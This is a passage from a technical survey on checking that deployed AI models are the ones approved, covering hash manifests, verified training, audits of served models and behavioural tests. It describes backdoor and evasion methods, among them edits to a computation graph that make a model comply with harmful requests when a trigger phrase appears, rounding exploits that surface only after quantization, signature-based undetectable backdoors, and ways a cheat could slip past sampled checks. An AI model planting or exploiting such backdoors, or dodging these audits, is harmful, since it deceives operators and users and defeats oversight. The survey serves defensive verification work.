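Suppose θ has 4,096 columns and Q has 41. The product then has only 1% as many numbers as θ, so some changes to θ leave it the same. But any 41 rows of a randomly chosen Q are almost certainly linearly independent, meaning that no combination of them adds up to zero unless every coefficient is zero. To keep the product the same, a cheat would therefore have to change more than 41 parameters in every row of θ they touched, unless the differences in the product were small enough to be lost in rounding.

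Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. It almost always detected undeclared changes to the training data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, but these changes were spread evenly over the run. If only a replay would expose a false step, and 1% of steps are replayed, someone who needs just one false step has a 99% chance of escaping detection. The same is true of a single altered memory block when 1% of blocks are sampled.

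The certificate is also only as trustworthy as the program that writes it, which runs on the trainer's own computer. The formal proof assumes a cryptographically secure way of showing that the program is genuine. The faster version that Liu and Sharma built uses an obfuscated program instead, and they assume that the trainer can't forge, extract or modify it. That assumption is weak, since cryptographers have broken many published designs of this kind. The fast version is probably adequate against a researcher tempted to improve a benchmark score, but it's much less convincing against a skilled attacker with full control of the machine.

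A valid certificate lets a verifier ask whether a particular text was in the training data. This helps a verifier who knows what the poisoned data looks like. If nobody knows, the trainer can declare the poisoned data and still get a valid certificate.

### Models that keep learning

Some models continue to train after release, using data from their own users. The ordinary digest check is useless for these, because every update changes the parameters and a mismatch is normal. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes a Merkle Weight Chain to record the changes. If W_t stands for the parameters after update t and B_t for the data used in that update, the chain is

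h_0 = HASH(W_0)

h_t = HASH(W_t || h_(t−1) || HASH(B_t)).

Each value in the chain depends on all the earlier ones. If a firm alters an old version of the model in its records, every later value changes, and a regulator who already holds the latest value will notice. But a firm that keeps the chain to itself until the audit can compute a new chain from a false history, so the regulator has to receive the values as the firm updates the model.

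The chain also doesn't show that training on B_t turned W_(t−1) into W_t. The firm can put any parameters into the formula, including ones with a backdoor, and still get a valid chain. To rule this out, someone would have to replay some of the updates, as in the two systems above.

Checking the formula also requires a lot of data, because it takes the parameters themselves as input. To recompute the chain for 1,000 updates of the example model, the regulator would need 16 TB of old versions. Replacing W_t with HASH(W_t) would reduce this to 64 bytes per update, and the regulator could request the full parameters only at points that looked suspicious.

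Nagaraj first develops the chain assuming that the firm reports honestly, then considers a firm that hides updates to avoid another review of its model. A regulator who sees only the firm's reports and the model's behaviour can measure that behaviour only to a limited precision, and Nagaraj proves that such a regulator will always miss some small changes to the parameters. Nagaraj recommends periodic inspections of the model itself, in which the regulator can hash the parameters directly and detect even the smallest difference from the version on record.

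These methods extend structural checks further back, but the checks still end at data or a base model that somebody declared to be good. If the fault is there, the only option left is to test the model's behavior, and such tests can easily miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody has guessed.

### Behaviour that nobody signed

A structural check works much better when the fault is in a file that the publisher forgot to sign. The approved parameters can then be harmless while the unsigned file changes the model's behaviour.

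The computation graph, the list of operations the machine performs, is one such place. Formats such as ONNX store it as data that anyone with the file can edit. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, added operations to the graphs of two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, without retraining them or changing their weights. The new operations check the user's message for a trigger phrase and, if they find it, shift the model's internal activations so that it is much less likely to refuse a harmful request.

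The original models refused all the harmful requests in the test. With the trigger, the altered Phi-3 complied with 62% of them and the altered Llama with 70%. Without the trigger, the altered models' ordinary replies looked no different from the originals'. The extra operations added about 5 milliseconds to a 400-millisecond response time, so an operator watching for slow or poor answers would be unlikely to notice the alteration.

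Schulz and colleagues say that traditional model checksums are ineffective against this attack. That is true of a checksum that covers only the weights, but the graph is part of the ONNX model, so a digest of all the model's files would change. ONNX models of more than 2 GB keep most of their weights in separate files, and an operator could verify those files but not the small one that contains the graph. The researchers recommend hashing or signing the full graph and keeping a public registry of the digests of trusted graphs.

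With safetensors files, the graph usually isn't in the model's folder. The configuration names an architecture, and the serving library contains the code for it. To get the same protection, the operator has to include the library in the approved set, for example by adding the digest of the container image that the server runs.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes a similar attack on the text files around a model. A wrapper script prepares the user's message for the model and formats the answer, using settings from a metadata file. The researchers hid a condition in the combination of these two files, so someone who inspected either one alone would see little to worry about. When the condition holds, the wrapper alters the finished answer. In the experiments it only inserted harmless text such as a banner, but a real attacker could reorder recommendations or remove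 a warning.

On five recent models, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. The researchers then tried four defences: a scan of the metadata, a scan of the wrapper, a filter for suspicious text, and Sigstore signatures that covered the model but not the wrapper or metadata. The attack still succeeded 68% to 82% of the time.

Partial signing leaves out the wrapper and metadata, so it can't interfere with them, yet the success rate for Llama 3.2 3B fell from 98% to 75% when it was used. The paper attributes values below 100% to how each task displays and reads answers, and to filtering by the defences. Partial signing filters nothing, so most of the fall presumably comes from display and reading, and the figures for the other defences may also overstate their effect.

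Signing the complete bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, blocks the attack, provided that users accept only the original publisher's signature.

The paper also proposes a program that compares the running wrapper's digest with a trusted one before each use. To avoid false alarms over formatting, the program normalizes whitespace before hashing. This is risky if the wrapper is written in Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to a condition. Unindenting a line can make the wrapper always run code that it previously ran only when a condition was met, and a digest that ignores indentation would not change. Hashing the unmodified file avoids this problem and causes only an occasional false alarm.

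Some components that affect a system's behaviour change too often for one lasting signature. Many systems look up documents in a search index and add them to the user's question before the model sees it. Operators may update this index every day. They can hash a snapshot of it, but they need a new manifest after each update. The manifest should also name the model that converts documents into vectors for searching, because an index only works with the model that built it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that if somebody updates that model and forgets to rebuild the index, the search returns less relevant documents without any error message. The new model and the old index could still match their own digests.

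### Conversions that break the match

In these cases, the publisher's root was correct but covered too few files. After quantization, the root no longer applies. Neither a faithful conversion nor a malicious one will match it, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

The result usually keeps the original model's name, although Cesarano and Monperrus warn that it can be measurably less accurate, especially on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning. The loss comes from rounding. In the simplest method, the software chooses a step size s for a group of parameters and replaces each parameter w with

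w' = s × round(w / s).

If s is 0.02, then 0.031 and 0.049 both become 0.04. But 0.049 and 0.051, which are much closer together, become 0.04 and 0.06. Two models that behave almost identically at full precision can therefore differ more after quantization.

Rounding could also let a dishonest publisher hide harmful behaviour that appears only after quantization. A parameter that rounds to 0.04 can have any full-precision value between 0.03 and 0.05 without affecting the quantized model. A publisher who knows which quantization method people will use could start from a harmful quantized model and adjust the full-precision parameters within these ranges until the full-precision version passed its tests. The publisher's signature would be genuine and the volunteer who quantized the model would have done nothing wrong, but users of the quantized model would get the harmful behaviour.

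Cesarano and Monperrus say that others can repeat quantization exactly and verify it by hashing, as they can a format conversion. The person who converts the model could make this easier by publishing a signed record of the original's root value, the conversion program's digest and settings, and the result's root value. Some quantization methods run the model on sample texts to decide how to round. For these methods, the record would also have to include a digest of the texts, and the calculation would have to round the same way on every machine.

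Preparing a model for a particular type of GPU can be harder to reproduce exactly. Compilers such as NVIDIA's TensorRT may time several versions of an operation and keep the fastest, so two runs on the same machine can produce different files. The operator then needs reference digests from a trusted machine, just as with a model that the serving program rearranges in GPU memory.

A faithful conversion can still produce a worse model. Schulz and colleagues cite a study by Louloudakis and Rajan, who ran an ONNX optimization tool on more than 500 models. About 9% of the optimizations crashed or produced an invalid model, and nearly 30% of the classification networks changed in accuracy. If an optimization reliably makes a model less accurate, repeating it will give the same digest and the same loss of accuracy. If a publisher has exploited the rounding, repeating the conversion will also produce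 the same model and digest. The converted model therefore needs its own tests and approval.

### The right parameters, run wrongly

Even without a conversion, verified parameters are only the input to a calculation that other software performs. Cesarano and Monperrus describe several places where this software can change a system's behaviour while the model files stay the same. A gateway decides which version of the model receives each request, and another layer may divide the traffic between groups of servers. An inference engine such as vLLM then translates the model into instructions for the GPU. A different translation or a new GPU driver can change the numerical results.

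Suppose a routing mistake sends 5% of requests to servers that still run last year's version of the example model. If the operator checks only the new servers, every digest matches. Testing from outside may not reveal the mistake quickly either, since a tester who sends 20 questions has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never reaching an old server. A structural check would find the problem immediately if it covered the routing configuration and every server that can receive requests.

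People who use a model through a company's online service can't make such checks, because they see only the answers. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a drop in GPT-4's accuracy on one test of identifying prime numbers, from 84% to 51% in three months. From the scores alone, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the parameters, the instructions given to the model or the serving software. A lower score on one narrow task doesn't show that the model got worse overall, but it would have mattered to anyone whose product depended on that task.

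An operator can add the serving software to the approved set, with digests for the inference engine, the driver and all the settings. Any unplanned update will then cause a mismatch. But if the approved inference engine has a bug, every server running that engine will still have the right digest for it. To find the bug, engineers need to compare the outputs with those of a working system, or at least notice that the answers are poor.

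AFTUNE checks the calculation itself. The provider records the numbers that pass between groups of layers while the model answers a question, and a trusted execution environment repeats part of the calculation. This can expose a provider who has substituted another model or made up an answer. It can also expose a faulty inference engine, unless the program that repeats the calculation has the same fault.

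As in TOPLOC, the checker has to tolerate small rounding differences. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16 numbers the differences were too large for a meaningful check of inference, and an attacker could hide changes among them. Using 4-byte numbers made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, but it would double the memory for the example model to 32 GB, and many operators use 2-byte numbers to avoid that. The check starts from the input the model received, so if the server used the wrong chat template, the environment would repeat the calculation on the wrong input and report no error.

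Digests are still useful after a behavioural test has found a problem. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system whose answers get worse over two weeks. During that time, engineers rebuild the search index, tighten an output filter and edit the model's instructions. Response times and error rates look normal. If the server has logged the digests of these components with every answer, the engineers can see which change came just before the decline. Otherwise they have to undo the changes one by one.

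### The right digest under the wrong name

A file can also be intact and work perfectly but have the wrong label. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a suite of 16 language models for studying how such models develop during training, with 154 released checkpoints of each. Anyone who uses these checkpoints to study training relies on each label to give the correct training step.

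In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared six Pythia models at eight points in their training. Before using any of the files, Xun's software hashed the parameters and checked that no two checkpoints of the same model had the same digest. One version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed this check because checkpoints with different step numbers contained identical parameters.

Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, examined the faulty copies in more detail. Pythia has a standard version of this model and a "deduped" version, which the developers describe as trained on data without duplicates. In one release of the standard version, all the checkpoints were the same and nearly identical to the final checkpoint of the deduped version. A later release included both single-file copies, which had the same fault, and copies split into several files, which were clones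 of the deduped model at the same step. Anyone requesting the standard model at step 1,000 could therefore get either of two wrong models, depending on which files the program loaded.

An ordinary digest check wouldn't have found this, because the hub delivered exactly the files it had stored under those names. Xun adds that checking the file sizes or loading the files wouldn't have revealed it either. The rule that different steps must have distinct digests works without a trusted reference. Training keeps changing the parameters, so if two steps have the same digest, at least one label must be wrong.

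The rule takes little compute to apply, since the software only has to look for repeats in a list of 154 digests, but it can't detect that somebody has swapped the labels of two checkpoints, because all the digests are still different. The clones of the deduped model also differ from one step to the next, so the software can find them only by comparing the deduped version's files with the standard version's. The rule is meant to catch accidental duplicates, and an attacker could get around it by changing one unimportant bit in each copy.

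A wider structural check could prevent most such mix-ups. When the training program saves a checkpoint, it can hash the file and sign the digest together with the model's name, the training data version and the step number. If somebody later uploads the file under another name, that name won't match the signed record.

For older models without such records, a simple test of behaviour can be enough. Xun used a sound copy of the 2.8-billion-parameter model to measure how well the model's outputs separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.534 at step 1,000 and 0.968 at step 143,000, the end of training. A file labelled step 1,000 that scored near 0.968 would almost certainly be mislabelled, even if its digest appeared nowhere else in the suite.

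## How semantic tests work and what they can detect

Xun's scoring of the Pythia checkpoints is a simple semantic test. Most such tests follow one of four designs, which differ in their inputs, comparisons and pass criteria.

| Design | Inputs | Comparison | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden inputs | A fixed list of ordinary requests | Each output with the one recorded from the reference model | An output differs, or differs by more than a set tolerance |
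| Sensitive samples | Inputs tuned so that small parameter changes move the output | Each output with the reference model's | Any output differs |
| Statistical comparison | A few prompts, each sent several times | All the answers with a similar collection from the reference model | The collections differ more than chance would explain |
| Task and safety tests | Questions with known answers, or requests the system should refuse | Each output with the right answer or a written rule | The score falls below a threshold |

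Golden inputs, sensitive samples and statistical comparisons test whether the system behaves like the reference model. Task and safety tests check whether its behaviour is acceptable. A system can pass one kind of test and fail the other. If the reference model gives a wrong dose for a medicine and nobody notices, the wrong dose becomes the recorded answer, so a perfect copy passes the first kind of test and a corrected model fails it. A quantized copy can also fail the first kind and still answer all of a hospital's questions correctly.

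### Golden inputs

To prepare golden inputs, the operator runs the reference model on a list of requests, reviews the answers and records them. Under the strictest rule, the deployed copy must return exactly the same text. The operator sets the temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens) to zero, so the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

A model's text can vary even at temperature zero. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers sent the same input 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters at that setting and got 80 different answers.

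The variation comes from rounding. The number of requests a server processes together can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which can change the rounding error. Usually this doesn't matter, but if two tokens have scores of 12.01 and 12.00, a tiny error can reverse their order, and once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too.

Some serving software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which makes exact matching possible on fixed hardware. LM-Fix can also compare exactly, because it repeats one calculation on one machine. Most other operators need some tolerance. They can ask for a single word or number and ignore the wording around it, or compare the probabilities of the first token and allow a small difference. A second language model can judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but it will also make mistakes. Any tolerance also hides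 faults smaller than the tolerance.

Golden inputs work best against faults that affect many answers, such as a wrong chat template or SilentStriker's bit flips, which ruin most maths answers. A subtle change to the parameters may leave a few hundred ordinary answers unchanged.

### Sensitive samples

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes inputs designed to reveal such subtle changes. It considers a customer who uploads an image-recognition network to a cloud service. The customer has the original network and can send images to the copy the service runs, but can't hash that copy.

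Some inputs reveal a parameter change much better than others. Take a model with one parameter, y = w × x, and suppose that w changes from 2.000 to 2.001. An input of 1 changes the output by only 0.001, but an input of 100 changes it by 0.1. For a real network, the software measures how strongly each output depends on each parameter, which is a derivative. If f(W, x) is the list of outputs for parameters W and input x, a sensitive sample v is

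v = argmax over x of ‖∂f(W, x) / ∂W‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the derivatives. This relies on the approximation that a small change in a parameter moves the output by the derivative times the change. Nobody knows in advance which parameters an attacker will alter, so the formula counts them all.

The software starts with a natural image and adjusts its pixels step by step to increase the sum, keeping each pixel between 0 and 255. It stops if the image differs too much from the original, because a strange image might alert a dishonest provider.

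A single sample cannot detect every change to a model's weights. If a neuron outputs zero for an image, changing the weights applied to that output does not affect the model's result. The software therefore generates 100 samples and selects a few that activate as many neurons as possible. In one example, ten samples together activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%.

He and colleagues tested the samples on several kinds of tampering. These are the detection rates when the service returns only its top answer:

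| Change to the network | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face-recognition network | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| "Stop" signs misread as other signs | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Parameters compressed from 32 to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

Tests with six samples detected compression 99.5% of the time. Ordinary images were far less effective, and tests with two of them detected the change to the traffic-sign network only 10.6% of the time.

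These results come from networks with at most 16 layers, and they don't carry over easily to today's language models. He and colleagues had no false alarms because their networks always gave the same output for the same input, which a busy language-model server may not do. Text is made of whole tokens, so software can't adjust it in tiny steps as it can a pixel. The researchers tuned the samples only to the last layer's weights, because all the attacks they knew of changed that layer. The method might do worse against an attacker who changed only earlier layers. It also can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate update, so the customer needs new samples after every update.

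Paul and Zuzak (2025) point out in *Michscan* that users often can't make sensitive samples themselves. People who license a model without seeing its parameters have to rely on the owner for test inputs, and the owner may refuse to provide them because they could leak details of the model. The same problem affects AID, a method that uses inputs close to the boundary between two answers.

Paul and Zuzak instead measured the electrical power that a small chip drew while running a model, and compared it with a recording made before anyone could have tampered with the device. They tried four small models and three kinds of tampering. Using five runs of the model per test, the method detected every alteration in 1,600 test cases without a false alarm. But the user needs a probe on the chip, so the method doesn't work for a remote service.

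### Comparing collections of answers

A language model that picks tokens at random can give a different answer to the same prompt every time, so one answer can't show whether the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares many answers from the reference model with many from the service under test. The hypothesis is that both sets come from the same probability distribution, and the auditor rejects it if they differ more than chance would explain.

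The test needs a measure of how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both texts have the same token or character, which is closely related to the Hamming distance. Writing k for this count (scaled in the actual test), p and p′ for two reference answers to a prompt, and q and q′ for two answers from the service, the statistic is

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)],

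where E means the average. The name stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service at 20, and one answer from each at 10. The result is 12 + 20 − 2 × 10 = 12. If the service ran the reference model, all three averages would be equal apart from chance, and the result would be about zero.

To see how large the statistic can get by chance, the auditor can pool all the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recompute the statistic. If the original value is larger than 95% of the recomputed ones, the auditor rejects the hypothesis, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

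In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. They compared original models with quantized versions and with versions that hid a watermark in their text. The median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was from 4-byte to 2-byte numbers. The test also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

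The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They counted a model as genuine whether it used 4-byte or 2-byte parameters, lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and repeated each test ten times. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the outputs of one differed from the genuine Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

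A company can fail the test without cheating or giving worse answers, for example because it used a different sampling setting. The test also misses a fair share of real changes, so passing it doesn't prove that a company is serving a faithful copy. Together AI disclosed that it used quantization, but its endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that none of the audited providers saw the results before publication.

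In 2025, other researchers proposed a rank-based test. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, and checks where the service's answer ranks among them by probability. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this test can't reliably distinguish a model with 8-bit parameters from the original.

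### Replaying an answer

Karvonen and colleagues get more information from each answer by removing most of the randomness. To pick a token at random, serving software such as vLLM adds a random number to every token's score and takes the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the seed, the model and the settings can repeat the choice.

In the Token-DiFR method, the verifier feeds the prompt and the service's complete answer into a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the copy computes what the next token should have been, given the preceding tokens the service actually produced, so one early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. Checking an answer this way takes much less time than generating it, because the model can process all the positions together.

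If the verifier's choice at some position is v and the service returned c, the score for that position is

δ = (ℓ[v] + T × g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T × g[c]).

Here ℓ is a token's score from the model, g is its random number and T is the temperature. If the tokens are the same, δ is zero. Suppose the totals are 9.31 for "large" and 9.30 for "big", and the service returned "big". Then δ is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If the service returned "purple", with a total of 4.20, δ is 5.11, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. The verifier caps extreme values and averages δ over many tokens.

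The verifier decides how large an average is suspicious by first running the correct model on hardware and software that it considers acceptable. The researchers did this for three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using two types of GPU and different ways of dividing the work. More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished 4-bit quantization from runs of the correct model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, lower precision in the model's cache, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

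A verifier who wants to catch small faults has to accept fewer kinds of honest system. For the 30-billion-parameter model, switching to another common serving library caused differences as large as those from the low-precision cache, and the researchers left that library out of their main results. Even without it, the averaged score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 for this model. It did so when the verifier used the same type of GPU and software as the service.

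A user can try the method at temperature zero without a seed. But a dishonest service could run the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others. To check the others, the user needs the seed and the service's exact method of picking tokens. The user also needs the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply the method to a model whose developer keeps them private.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested Activation-DiFR, in which the service sends compressed copies of the model's internal numbers. The method detected 4-bit quantization within two tokens and needed less data than TOPLOC, the method INTELLECT-2 uses. Neither method can prove that the model generated the text, because a service could write any text, run the model on it and send the correct internal numbers.

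### Scores and thresholds

Task and safety tests don't need a reference model. The operator asks questions with known answers, or makes requests that the system should refuse, and sets a minimum score.

The score depends partly on which questions the test includes. If a model answers 80% of a large pool of questions correctly, its score on 200 of them has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. A model that has dropped to 77% could easily outscore a sound one tested on a different 200. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 1,600 questions. Using the same questions every time removes most of this noise when the operator compares two versions, but the operator then learns little about how the model answers other questions.

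An average can also hide a serious fault in a small group of questions. If 2% of a hospital's test questions are about doses, a model that gets all of them wrong loses only two percentage points. The hospital should set a separate, stricter threshold for dose questions.

A change in a model's behaviour doesn't always show up in its accuracy score. Gao and colleagues compared their statistic with accuracy on a set of programming problems and found only a moderate correlation. Two versions of Llama 3.1 had similar scores, both solving fewer than 10% of the problems, although one gave plausible but incorrect code and the other gave nonsense such as long rows of exclamation marks.

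### How many tests detect a fault

Let e be the share of possible test inputs on which a fault shows. A randomly chosen input misses the fault with probability 1 − e. If the operator runs n independent tests, the probability that they all miss it is (1 − e)^n, so the probability of detecting the fault is

1 − (1 − e)^n.

For a 95% chance of detection, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e), which is close to 3/e when e is small.

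| Share of inputs on which the fault shows | Chance that 1,000 tests find it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 99.996% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.1% | About 3 million |
| One in a billion | About one in a million | About 3 billion |

If a system passes 299 tests, the operator can be fairly confident that e is below 1%. Even then, faults may be too common, since a service that handles a million requests a day with a 0.5% fault rate would give 5,000 faulty answers daily.

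The formula assumes independent tests. Ten rewordings of the same question will often all pass or all fail, so they may provide little more information than one. The value of e also depends on how the operator chooses inputs. In the traffic-sign experiment, two ordinary images detected the change 10.6% of the time, so e was about 5.5%. At that rate, the customer would need 54 ordinary images for a 95% chance of detecting the change. Two sensitive samples did better than that, because the software had chosen images on which the change was very likely to show.

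With a backdoor, by contrast, the attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary inputs almost never contain, so e may be one in a billion or less, and a few thousand more tests make no practical difference. Testers can raise e by trying likely triggers, but if they guess badly, the model will pass every test.

### The cost of false alarms

Extra tests also produce extra false alarms. Suppose each test fails falsely 0.1% of the time because of rounding or a badly written comparison. If the operator runs 300 tests and any failure raises an alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is

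1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%.

An operator who runs the tests every hour would get about six false alarms a day and would probably soon start ignoring them.

The operator could require two failures instead of one. This reduces the false-alarm rate to about 3.7%, but makes real faults harder to detect. For a fault that shows on 1% of inputs, the chance of detection with 300 tests falls from 95% to 80%. Getting back to 95% takes 473 tests, which raises the false-alarm rate to about 8%.

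Repeating only the failed tests usually works better. If the false failures are random, the chance that a given test fails twice is one in a million, and the chance that this happens to any of the 300 is about 0.03%. A fault that always affects the same inputs will still show. But a prompt with two almost equally likely answers may keep failing on a sound system, so the operator should remove such prompts beforehand. An intermittent fault can disappear on the second attempt, for instance if only some servers are faulty and the repeated request reaches a sound one. The operator should record first failures and look into any that become frequent.

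### Auditing answers against a committed model

The same calculations apply to audits of services that keep their parameters secret. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the provider starts by publishing a hash of the full-precision model, which commits the provider to one model without revealing it. The provider then sends, with every answer, a digest of the scores from which the running model picked its tokens.

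An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and asks for a proof only after receiving an answer. The provider must then verifiably run the committed model, making it follow the original answer's tokens. The result shows how far the model's probabilities at each step were from the recorded ones. As in Token-DiFR, replaying the same tokens prevents one small difference from changing everything after it.

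Guo and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. If one model gives "yes" a 70% chance and "no" 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1. When the provider ran Llama 3 70B honestly with 2-byte numbers, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of the steps. That share rose to 1.7% with 1-byte numbers and to 11% when the provider substituted the much smaller 8B model. The auditor flags an answer if too many of its steps exceed a fixed distance.

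With a very strict limit on false flags, the auditor caught 1.3% to 10.3% of the answers from models with 1-byte numbers, and 42% to 99% of the answers from substituted models. Catching a small share of bad answers can be enough, because a provider has to cheat often to save much money. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor detects 1% of the bad answers, each audit has a 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%, chance of flagging a bad answer. About 3,000 audits then give a 95% chance of at least one flag.

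But to avoid accusing an honest provider, Guo and colleagues raise an alarm only after more than three flags in 3,000 audits. A provider who cheats at this rate produces three flags on average, so the chance of an alarm is only about 35% per day. If the auditor repeats these audits every day, the chance of a month without an alarm is about two in a million. The auditor would need roughly 7,750 audits for a 95% chance of an alarm on the first day.

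Guo and colleagues estimate that the test falsely flags fewer than one in 100,000 honest answers, which would put the daily chance of a false alarm below one in ten million. They could test only thousands of answers, so they extrapolated this rate from the most extreme values they saw. Under the 3/e rule, 3,000 honest answers without a false flag exclude only rates above about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, an honest provider would face an alarm on about 35% of days. The true rate is probably much lower, but an auditor should collect more data before accusing anyone.

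The paper says that the method works without trusted hardware, but the tested version avoids only the need for special GPUs and still runs the proof in a protected region on an Intel processor. The proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, which is manageable for the provider if audits are rare. Purely cryptographic proofs would take much longer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds for each token of a 7-billion-parameter model.

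IMMACULATE detects someone who cheats on many requests to save money. It does not protect against someone who alters one answer in a billion, or against a fault in the committed model, such as a backdoor.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

With unlimited imagination and patience, testers might eventually find a trigger phrase. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that even such a search would have no realistic chance of finding.

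In a hypothetical case, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns a model that scores well on the bank's tests. The company also keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it. It can then sell this service to applicants.

The first construction works for any model and uses a digital signature. The company adds a component that checks whether small details of the input, such as the lowest bits of an image's pixels, form a valid signature. If they do, the component gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise the original model answers. A tester who found an input on which the two models differed would have forged a signature, which isn't feasible without the private key, even with unrestricted use of both models. If a random input had one chance in 2^128 of containing a valid signature, a tester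 would need about 10^39 random tests for a 95% chance of detecting the component.

Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones either, just as reading signed letters doesn't help anyone forge a signature on another letter. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build the backdoor so that the bank can't remove it by training the model a little further.

This backdoor is undetectable only to someone who can't look inside the model. An engineer who examines the architecture closely can see the signature mechanism (TechTalks, *Machine learning has a backdoor problem*, 2022).

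The second construction withstands inspection of all the parameters, the architecture and the training data, but the proof covers only two simple types of model. In one, random Fourier features, the software computes many cosines of the input with randomly chosen coefficients, then learns how to add up the results. The attacker follows the same procedure but chooses coefficients with a hidden pattern. A particular secret change to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer. Distinguishing these coefficients from truly random ones would require solving continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible because the problem is at least as hard as certain lattice problems. The other type is a neural network with a single hidden layer, and its proof assumes that a different problem, sparse principal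 component analysis, is hard.

Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under these assumptions is broader than what they proved. Inspection can expose the general construction, and the proof for the hidden one doesn't extend to large language models. It may be possible to hide a backdoor this well in a language model, but they didn't prove it.

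*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit to what attackers can do by poisoning training data. If the rule that defines the trigger enters the model only through labels on training examples, training must learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can therefore run the same procedure and get a program that recognises triggers. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable and both failed when it was cryptographically hard.

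This is of limited help to someone testing a model before release, because they need examples of triggered inputs, which usually aren't available until someone has discovered the attack. The result also concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. Kaneko says this limit doesn't apply to the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker tampers with the model or with the random numbers used in training.

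A digest can still reveal these backdoors if the user has a clean reference. Suppose the bank approved an honest model, recorded its root value, and later received a copy with the signature mechanism. No feasible number of test applications would show a difference, but the files contain different bytes, so their digests differ. The same is true if somebody replaces an honest set of random coefficients with the attacker's. The proof shows that nobody can tell whether the coefficients came from an honest source, but comparing them with an approved set is easy.

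The bank in the original situation has no clean reference, because the company's model had the backdoor from the start. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the company used them. If the training is also exactly repeatable, the bank could pay a second company to run it with the same data and random numbers, and compare the two digests.

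## Using both kinds of check in production

An operator who runs both kinds of check learns little if the checks cover different models. Suppose a laboratory tested last month's version of the example model and the servers now run this month's. Every digest matches the new root value and the laboratory's scores are good, but nobody has tested the model now answering users.

### Tying test results to a root value

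A tester can prevent this mix-up by signing a record that contains both the scores and the root value of the tested files. CoSAI writes such claims as "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". The root shows which files the scores describe, since different models can share a name. It gives no evidence of how the model behaves, so the record needs the scores too.

A record for the example model needs at least these entries:

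| Entry | Content | Problem if the tester leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Root value | The root of the full manifest | The scores could belong to another model |
| Test-suite digest | A digest of the questions, expected answers and scoring program | Somebody could switch to easier questions or more lenient scoring |
| Serving configuration | Digests of the serving software and settings, and the type of GPU | The same files could behave differently elsewhere |
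| Scores | 1,290 of 1,600 questions right | Nobody could see how narrowly the model passed |
| Thresholds | At least 1,248 right | The tester could pick a pass mark to suit the scores |
| Date | The day of the test | Users couldn't tell that a result was old |
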